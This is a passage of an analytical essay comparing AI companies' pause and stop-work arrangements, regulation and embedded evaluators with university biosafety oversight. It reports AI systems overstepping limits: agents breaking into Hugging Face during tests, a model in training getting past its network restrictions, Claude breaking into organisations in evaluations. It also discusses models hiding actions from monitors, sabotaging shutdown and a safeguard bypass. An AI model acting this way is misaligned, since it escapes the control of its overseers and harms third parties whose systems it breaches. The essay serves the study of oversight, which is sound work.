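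These changes move the checks from release to training, when a company has spent less on the model, but they do not give the advisory group a veto. The staff behind the reviews may also have changed. OpenAI had kept its Preparedness team through earlier reorganisations, but dissolved it in August and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

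One new rule at OpenAI resembles stop-work authority. It covers alerts from the monitoring that the company extended after the Hugging Face break-in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary goes to safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

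Under the 30-minute rule, people who are unsure have to stop. By contrast, when the biosafety officer suspects that a centrifuge is leaking, it keeps running until she persuades someone that it is. But the 30-minute rule applies to one activity at a time, and a team cannot use it to hold back a finished model whose safeguards it considers weak.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards were sufficient. If they decided to go ahead, they first had to tell the board and the trust that elects most board members. Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who also helped oversee the development of its main models. He had far more formal authority than a biosafety officer,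 but he was also partly responsible for the work he was judging.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The Semafor article *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a pause by one company may do little good if an equally capable and less careful rival continues. But a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue.

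Anthropic had loosened a commitment before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the definition was incomplete. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the original policy with a revision in October 2024 and had defined the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. Obsolete points out that Anthropic had not published the detailed warning signs it had also promised.

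OpenAI has a narrower exception for competition. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. A university cannot relax containment in a Level 3 laboratory because another university has done so.

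Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case before the general release of a model that reaches a critical capability level, and a corporate governance body, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, has to find the case adequate. A September 2025 revision extended the requirement to some large internal uses. On paper, this is the closest of the three to a biosafety committee, because a body has to approve the model before release. But the framework does not list the members of these bodies or describe what happens if a senior executive disagrees with them.

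### The frameworks beside a university stop order

The table compares Ohio State University's policy with the companies' rules on the five features of stop-work authority. OpenAI has two columns because its release decisions and its response to alerts work differently. The Anthropic column describes its policy before the February 2026 changes.

| Feature | Ohio State | OpenAI, releases | OpenAI, alerts | Anthropic, before February 2026 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
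|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop work | The biosafety officer, with the compliance office and committee heads | The chief executive or a designee, advised by the Safety Advisory Group, and the board | Safety, security and research teams | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
| Trigger | Failure to make required corrections | High or Critical capability without adequate safeguards | A serious alert that nobody can dismiss within 30 minutes | A capability threshold without the required safeguards | A critical capability level without an adequate safety case |
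| Immediate effect | An order, open to appeal | No release, and for Critical models safeguards during development too | The team is expected to pause that activity | No release, and in some cases a pause in training | No general release |
| Who can lift it | Not stated, though the vice president decides appeals | The chief executive or a designee | Not stated | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The governance body |
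| Protection | None stated | A policy for raising concerns | None stated | Anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation | None stated |

At Ohio State, the authority to stop work belongs to someone other than the person running it. At OpenAI, the chief executive is responsible for the product and also decides whether to hold it back and when to release it. OpenAI and Anthropic offer more protection to people who report a problem than Ohio State's policy does, but that protection helps mainly after a decision has gone wrong. A technician at a US Department of Energy laboratory can stop work alone, but apart from the 30-minute rule, none of these policies gives an ordinary safety researcher that power.

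### What brought about the delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work in 2026. Their public statements partly explain why, but include much less about who asked for each delay.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The evidence about Astra came from assessing the model, which is safety work.

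Altman announced the pause himself, and The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety. Neither account says whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the pause, or whether anyone had asked for it before the break-in. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said people could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, "as long as it takes". Her statement shows that she supported the pause publicly, but not that she could have ordered it.

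The September pause had a clearer trigger. After a model in training got past its network restrictions on September 20, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on a Chinese technology site. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) cites TechCrunch as linking the pause to a series of incidents. Who gave the order is not public. Whoever it was stopped all the most capable models, although stopping only the one that got past its restrictions would have been cheaper.

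The best evidence that safety findings stopped a product is the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated model that OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU attributes the decision to concerns voiced by OpenAI researchers. Those researchers may have belonged to a safety team or to the group that built the model, and the reports do not name the person who accepted their advice. OpenAI had been selling the previous Astra for less than a month, so it probably lost less by holding back the update than it would have by holding back the original.

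Anthropic's first delay came in the summer, when it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It disclosed this on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month earlier, KTVU reports, staff who had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs had found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Anthropic announced that finding after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so that incident may well have prompted the review that led to the pause. Who ordered the pause is again not public.

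Anthropic's delay, announced on November 30, is the clearest case of an executive decision. It moved the start of pre-training for the company's next model from November to January. According to Mathur, Amodei wrote that the company wanted to meet a higher standard and was not responding to an incident or a credible concern about one. He considered the six-week delay substantial because leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

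Accounts differ on what Anthropic has paused. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, whereas Mathur and HuffPost Greece describe a delay in pre-training. Amodei has not said whether Anthropic's safety staff asked for six weeks, wanted longer or learned of the plan from him. Anthropic's leaders chose to wait, though their own rules may not have required it. The delay did not result from the company's promise to pause, which it had weakened nine months earlier.

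### Earlier launches that went ahead

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major models before release. In 2022, without the board's approval, Microsoft gave some users in India a test version of its Bing search engine that used GPT-4, which was not yet public. The New York Times reported this in June 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied it and later acknowledged it.

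The joint board could not stop a test it did not know about. Texas A&M's regulator had the same problem when the university failed to report infections. More worryingly, Kokotajlo said the board did not prevent a wider launch after it learned of the test. He was a critic of OpenAI when he gave this account, but Microsoft's acknowledgement supports its central fact.

The second episode is OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date, and that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

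Nobody has shown that GPT-4o was dangerous in the ways the tests covered, so the rushed tests may have produced the right result. The problem is that OpenAI set the launch date before the tests were finished. A test can delay a release only if there is time to act on a bad result, and a safety team that finds a problem two days before a public event has to ask for a much more disruptive delay than a team that finds it a month earlier.

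The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions further reports, from around April 2025, that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, a senior member of its safety staff, said that automation had helped the company find "a good balance". That is plausible for tests that a computer can score, but less so for work such as deciding whether an unexpected result is an error or a warning.

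### Two explanations for the same pauses

The 2026 record looks better than the record from 2022 to 2024. One explanation is that safety findings can now stop valuable products. Another is that executives stop products when it suits the company and cite safety because it is the most respectable reason.

The cost of the pauses gives the first explanation some support. OpenAI's new security standards caused significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security, and the company said in November that its training pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's report. Amodei also described Anthropic's delays as costly. These are the companies' own statements, and none included a figure. But 11 days without training or testing the most capable models must have been expensive for a company whose rivals were still working, and it is hard to see what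 OpenAI would have gained from inventing a reason for the pause.

The sceptical explanation for the August pause is more plausible. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, reports that Altman still expected to launch new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Investors had just learned that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18 percent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some online commenters suspected that "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders cannot tell a safety pause from a failed run.

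Financial pressure could make a company that has disappointed its investors want an excuse for slow progress, but it also gives the company a strong reason to hurry. Anthropic's share price is also ambiguous evidence. It was up 8 percent after the company announced its delay, according to the Financial Times, cited by HuffPost Greece. If investors reward caution, a delay is not much of a sacrifice. But Amodei could not have counted on that reaction, and one day's trading may have had other causes.

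In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He counts the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The allegation is untested, but the case could still matter because a court may see internal messages that show who wanted to stop and when.

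Both explanations may be partly right. Executives may take safety findings seriously when the delay would last a few weeks and ignore them when it would lose the company its lead. The pauses of 2026 do not rule this out, since none is known to have lasted longer than about two months. They also came in a period of public scandal, when continuing as normal had drawbacks too. A more demanding test would be a long delay to an important model when there is no scandal and a rival is about to launch.

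### Records that could settle the question

Public records of disagreement would help most. OpenAI already documents what the Safety Advisory Group receives, what it decides and why. The company could publish the group's dated recommendation for every major model alongside the final decision. If the group recommended a costly delay before any incident became public and the chief executive agreed, that would be good evidence that findings can stop products. Readers could also judge the reasons when the chief executive released a model over the group's objection.

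If executives accepted every recommendation, the record would be harder to interpret. They might be listening to the group, or the group, whose members they appoint, might be avoiding recommendations they would refuse. It is similarly hard to interpret the record of a biosafety committee that approves every protocol. To tell the difference, someone would need to see the drafts and informal requests that came before the recommendations, such as a researcher's suggestion of a month's delay that a manager talked down to a week.

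If a company also published its conditions for restarting when it stopped, outsiders could check whether it had met them or had resumed because a deadline was near. OpenAI described the work it did during its August pause, such as attacking its own research environments to find weaknesses. According to 刘, commenters asked what evidence would let users verify that the work was complete.

Outside evaluators could supply some of this evidence, but their terms limit what they can publish about disputes among staff. OpenAI admitted four groups of evaluators in November. One of them, Apollo Research, can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a researcher told Apollo that a manager had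 rejected a request for delay. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo could not establish it independently, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

### The power to halt everything in a day

A biosafety officer's main difficulty is a professor who refuses to stop. The professor controls a room, a freezer and a group of loyal students, and the university may need months of letters and committee meetings to make the professor stop. An AI researcher who wants to continue a large training run needs the company's chips, which the company can turn off. According to IT之家, OpenAI has built a central system that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. The system is built into the infrastructure the models run on, so the research team doesn't have to write or use a shutdown procedure.

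OpenAI's pause in September covered all its most capable models, including those of researchers who had done nothing wrong, and there are no reports that any researcher refused to comply. No university has a comparable power to stop research. The government took 50 days to halt research at Fort Detrick after the incident there, and the *Brucella* work at Texas A&M continued for about 14 months after a worker fell ill. A leading researcher at an AI company has few ways to defy an order alone, though researchers can still threaten to leave together, as they did in 2023.

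The weak point is therefore the judgement of the person who gives the order. A chief executive who underestimates a danger, or who thinks a rival would be more reckless, can keep every model running even if the whole safety team objects. The same executive can also stop the models and restart them two days later. At Texas A&M, by contrast, the CDC decided when research could resume, so the university could not restart it by declaring its own problems solved.

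Giving one person the decision also makes honest advice more important. If a biosafety officer softens a warning to a professor, others may still notice the hazard, such as the committee, the department head or a later inspector. But if an AI company's safety staff soften a warning to the chief executive, the person who can stop the model may never learn how worried they were. OpenAI instructs its advisory group to keep its recommendations as non-disruptive as possible. This is sensible when two safeguards work equally well, but it could also encourage members to ask for less than they think necessary.

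A company could reduce its dependence on one person's judgement by copying the rule at UMass Dartmouth. The chief executive could still stop any model, but could not release one or resume a suspended training run without a safety committee's agreement. The board would need to appoint the committee's members, because a chief executive with the power to replace them could remove anyone who objected. The committee would sometimes block a safe model, and if only one company had such a committee, the delays would help its rivals. This is one reason Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block dangerous models at every company.

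## Outside rules and evaluators that back safety staff in AI companies

At the university that Basbug and colleagues studied, professors who had ignored two letters from the safety staff gave in after the third, which threatened closure and a report to the federal agencies funding the laboratory. An internal officer is harder to ignore when an outside body can act on the same finding, because her superiors cannot end the matter by overruling her.

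To back safety staff, an outside body must learn what they found and have the power to act on it. The CDC could suspend research at Texas A&M, but it did not learn of the infections there for about a year. AI companies don't depend on a funding agency, and no US regulator registers developers of dangerous models the way laboratories that hold select agents are registered. Governments have begun to demand information from these companies and, less often, to claim the power to stop them.

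### A federal order without published rules

The closest US parallel to the suspension at Texas A&M came in June 2026. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to its latest models. The White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations.

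A few days after Anthropic released its model Fable, officials learned of a way around some of its safeguards, according to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, a commentary on the dispute. It was unclear how serious the weakness was or how precisely the officials had described it to the company.

The government can therefore quickly take a valuable model away from customers, but June's order did little to strengthen safety staff. The CDC gave Texas A&M a list of violations to correct, and a biosafety officer elsewhere could show that list to a dean. An AI safety researcher could not tell an executive which test result would bring another such order, or what would get it lifted. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, adds that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten protected speech. Unpredictable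 penalties might also make a company's lawyers discourage staff from putting their doubts in writing.

### Responsibilities and resources under the European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

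Companies can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to assigning responsibility for severe risks at every level of the company and to giving the people responsible appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team that cannot get enough computing power for its tests can therefore argue that the company is breaking a commitment to a regulator. But the code does not define "appropriate" as a share of the company's computing power, so executives can dispute how much the team should get.

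The code also bars the executive who monitors risk management from being responsible for research or product development. Jared Kaplan had a similar combination of jobs when he was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and helped oversee its main models. In biosafety, the select agent rules require an institution to give its Responsible Official enough authority, but they do not stop the official's superior from caring mostly about grants.

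Reporting is less certain. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks uncertainty about which incidents the law covers may be part of the reason. Texas A&M similarly argued that it did not have to report Q fever exposures among workers who had not fallen ill. In both cases, the organisation that a report would harm was the first to decide whether it had to make one.

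### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, the group most like biosafety officers. A large developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe the danger existed, which partly addresses the fear of being punished for an honest mistake.

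Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. This lets a researcher's warning reach them without going through a manager who would soften it. But a company can finish testing a model long before the next quarterly update. OpenAI reportedly tested GPT-4o in about a week.

The law may also fail to cover broader fears. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, Axios had reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. An employee with a test result showing that a model evades its monitors could probably point to a specific danger, but one who only thinks the industry is moving too fast probably could not. Even when the law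 protects a report, it does not require the company to wait.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028, which is too late for models that companies are training now. An auditor could ask a safety researcher what she found and whether anyone acted on it, so a manager would know that someone outside the company might read her findings.

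Anthropic supported state laws requiring companies to publish their safety practices, but argued in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was no longer enough. Evidence from biosafety is consistent with that view. In their third letter, the safety staff threatened closure as well as a report to the funding agencies, whereas years of accident reports from the University of North Carolina did not stop its coronavirus research.

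### Evaluators with company laptops

Some outsiders now work inside the companies. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that independent evaluators get offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

In October, Anthropic gave access to six employees of METR, an outside evaluator. Under the terms described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

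Suppose a safety researcher finds that a model sometimes hides its actions from monitors, and her manager calls the problem minor. Staff at METR, an outside evaluator, could read the same results and publish a different judgement, so the manager would have to expect that outsiders might learn of it. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The evaluators may therefore hear about the result before it appears in a formal report, but they cannot stop the release.

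Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider loosening this requirement after the review. Apollo Research faces limits on publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

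Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing their examiners inside large banks, but METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and that six people could not audit a leading AI company. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, or nearly 900 for each evaluator. Many of those employees are not involved in training models, but the evaluators also have to read what the company's AI agents write.

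The evaluators' independence is also disputed. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that Open Philanthropy has funded METR, and that an Open Philanthropy co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties give executives at rival companies a reason to dismiss METR's findings, though they don't show that METR has softened any.

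Anthropic's other main partner is the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will be able to watch models in training and speak to employees, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic pays for this work directly, though it wants pooled or government funding in the long term. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on the day of the announcement. They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess and not to be paid based on their findings. Accenture may struggle to meet the first condition because it helps clients adopt AI. Commercial biosafety committees have a similar weakness.

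### The White House accord

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and the government cannot enforce it in court.

How much the board committee helps a safety team depends on whether staff can approach it without the chief executive's permission. OpenAI already had a safety committee on its board, but the chief executive could still release a model without its prior approval. The external auditor could help more if it chose what to examine and the directors received its full report.

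The most visible changes since then have been the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, which both companies had promised before signing. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

### Proposals to let the government halt training

On November 30, Amodei asked Congress to go much further. A company would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, not just before releasing it. Government agencies or third parties they license would test models. According to a summary in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a Hot Air column hostile to him, the government could block training, internal use or release if it found an unacceptable risk and followed a defined administrative process.

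Amodei also proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic's own voluntary wait for capabilities research is 14 days, which suggests how long it thinks it can wait while rivals are not required to. With a compulsory wait, safety staff would get two or three months for tests without having to persuade an executive to postpone anything.

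Hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity was hard to compare between companies and did not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning.

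Two bills from July would also give federal officials power to intervene. The table compares them with the companies' proposals.

| Proposal | Who could halt a model | Grounds | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | The government | Unacceptable risk | Agencies or licensed third parties, plus embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI's essay | Nobody named | Inadequate safeguards at a capability threshold | Nobody named |
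| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The commerce secretary | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Licensed independent assessors |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security secretary | An incident such as a model sabotaging a shutdown | Federal auditors and inspectors |

The details of the FRONTIER Act come from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes an earlier draft by the same sponsors. That draft would have sent licensed auditors into large developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, to check whether each company was following the safety plan it had written.

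Under the Kill Switch Act, officials could start by ordering a company to limit access or disable one capability, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company would carry out the order and then prove it had done so. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

But the bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve a system the company offers to others. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, using a model OpenAI had not released. The bill would therefore give little support to a safety researcher who found the same behaviour during testing, when a pause would do the most good.

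A federal law could also take away outside support for safety staff. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. In September President Trump called the fear that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

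### Whether the rules would protect the largest companies

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that large companies with one family of models could absorb the fixed costs, but that these costs would be too high for the many small custom models businesses use. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

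Fixed costs favour large companies. A hypothetical $10 million audit would take 2 percent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but 0.02 percent for one earning $50 billion. The two bills partly address this. The Kill Switch Act applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and bring in at least $500 million a year, and the FRONTIER Act adjusts its audits to a company's revenue and resources.

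AI safety advocates reply to Sacks that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and modify them. That is a reason to regulate small models, but doing so would conflict with the exemptions that make the charge of capture less convincing. A rule based on what a model can do would be better than one based on revenue, if regulators could test for dangerous capabilities cheaply. The select agent rules similarly depend on the pathogen rather than the laboratory's budget.

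The charge is stronger against rules that companies would run themselves. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* asks who would select the evaluators, and whether an industry body should decide how much risk society accepts. This objection applies more to OpenAI's proposal than to Amodei's latest one, because OpenAI's leaves the limits to an agreement among companies. A government veto could still help Anthropic by slowing its rivals, but it would apply to Anthropic too. Others think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

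### Internal audit and separate lines of responsibility

Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, has argued that developers should also adopt an arrangement common in other large companies. The people who build and run a product are responsible for its risks. Risk specialists advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board instead of senior management. In a university, the principal investigator would be in the first group and the biosafety officer in the second. The auditor would inspect both the laboratory and the biosafety office.

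Schuett expects auditors to find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate view of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He acknowledges that auditing slows work, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that much depends on the auditors' ability. The European code includes a similar role for internal audit.

Biosafety gives reasons for caution about relying on formal rules and audits. Eastern had clear lines of responsibility and passed its outside audit on paper, yet many professors knew little about the system. Its biosafety officers had formal authority but could not keep their rule about doors. An internal auditor who came once a year with a checklist could also be out of touch.

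However, an auditor does not need the standing with researchers that a safety team needs. The safety team has to persuade researchers to report odd results before explaining them away. The auditor can work from records, which AI companies keep in much greater detail than laboratories do. She could trace a finding from the first message about it to the summary the directors received, and check whether "this model may help attackers" had become "further review recommended". She could also list every request for a delay that a manager refused.

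Too much auditing could damage the safety team's relationships with researchers. Eastern's health physicists learned a lot because they fixed small faults without reporting them, and researchers might stop confiding in safety staff if every conversation ended up in an audit file. A company could let its safety team settle minor problems informally but require a record whenever someone raised a danger serious enough to delay a model.

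The auditor's authority would also depend on the board's. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in 2023 and had to take him back within a week, so an auditor who reported only to them would have had little protection. If the law also required the auditor to send serious findings to a regulator, the regulator would still have them even if the directors were replaced.
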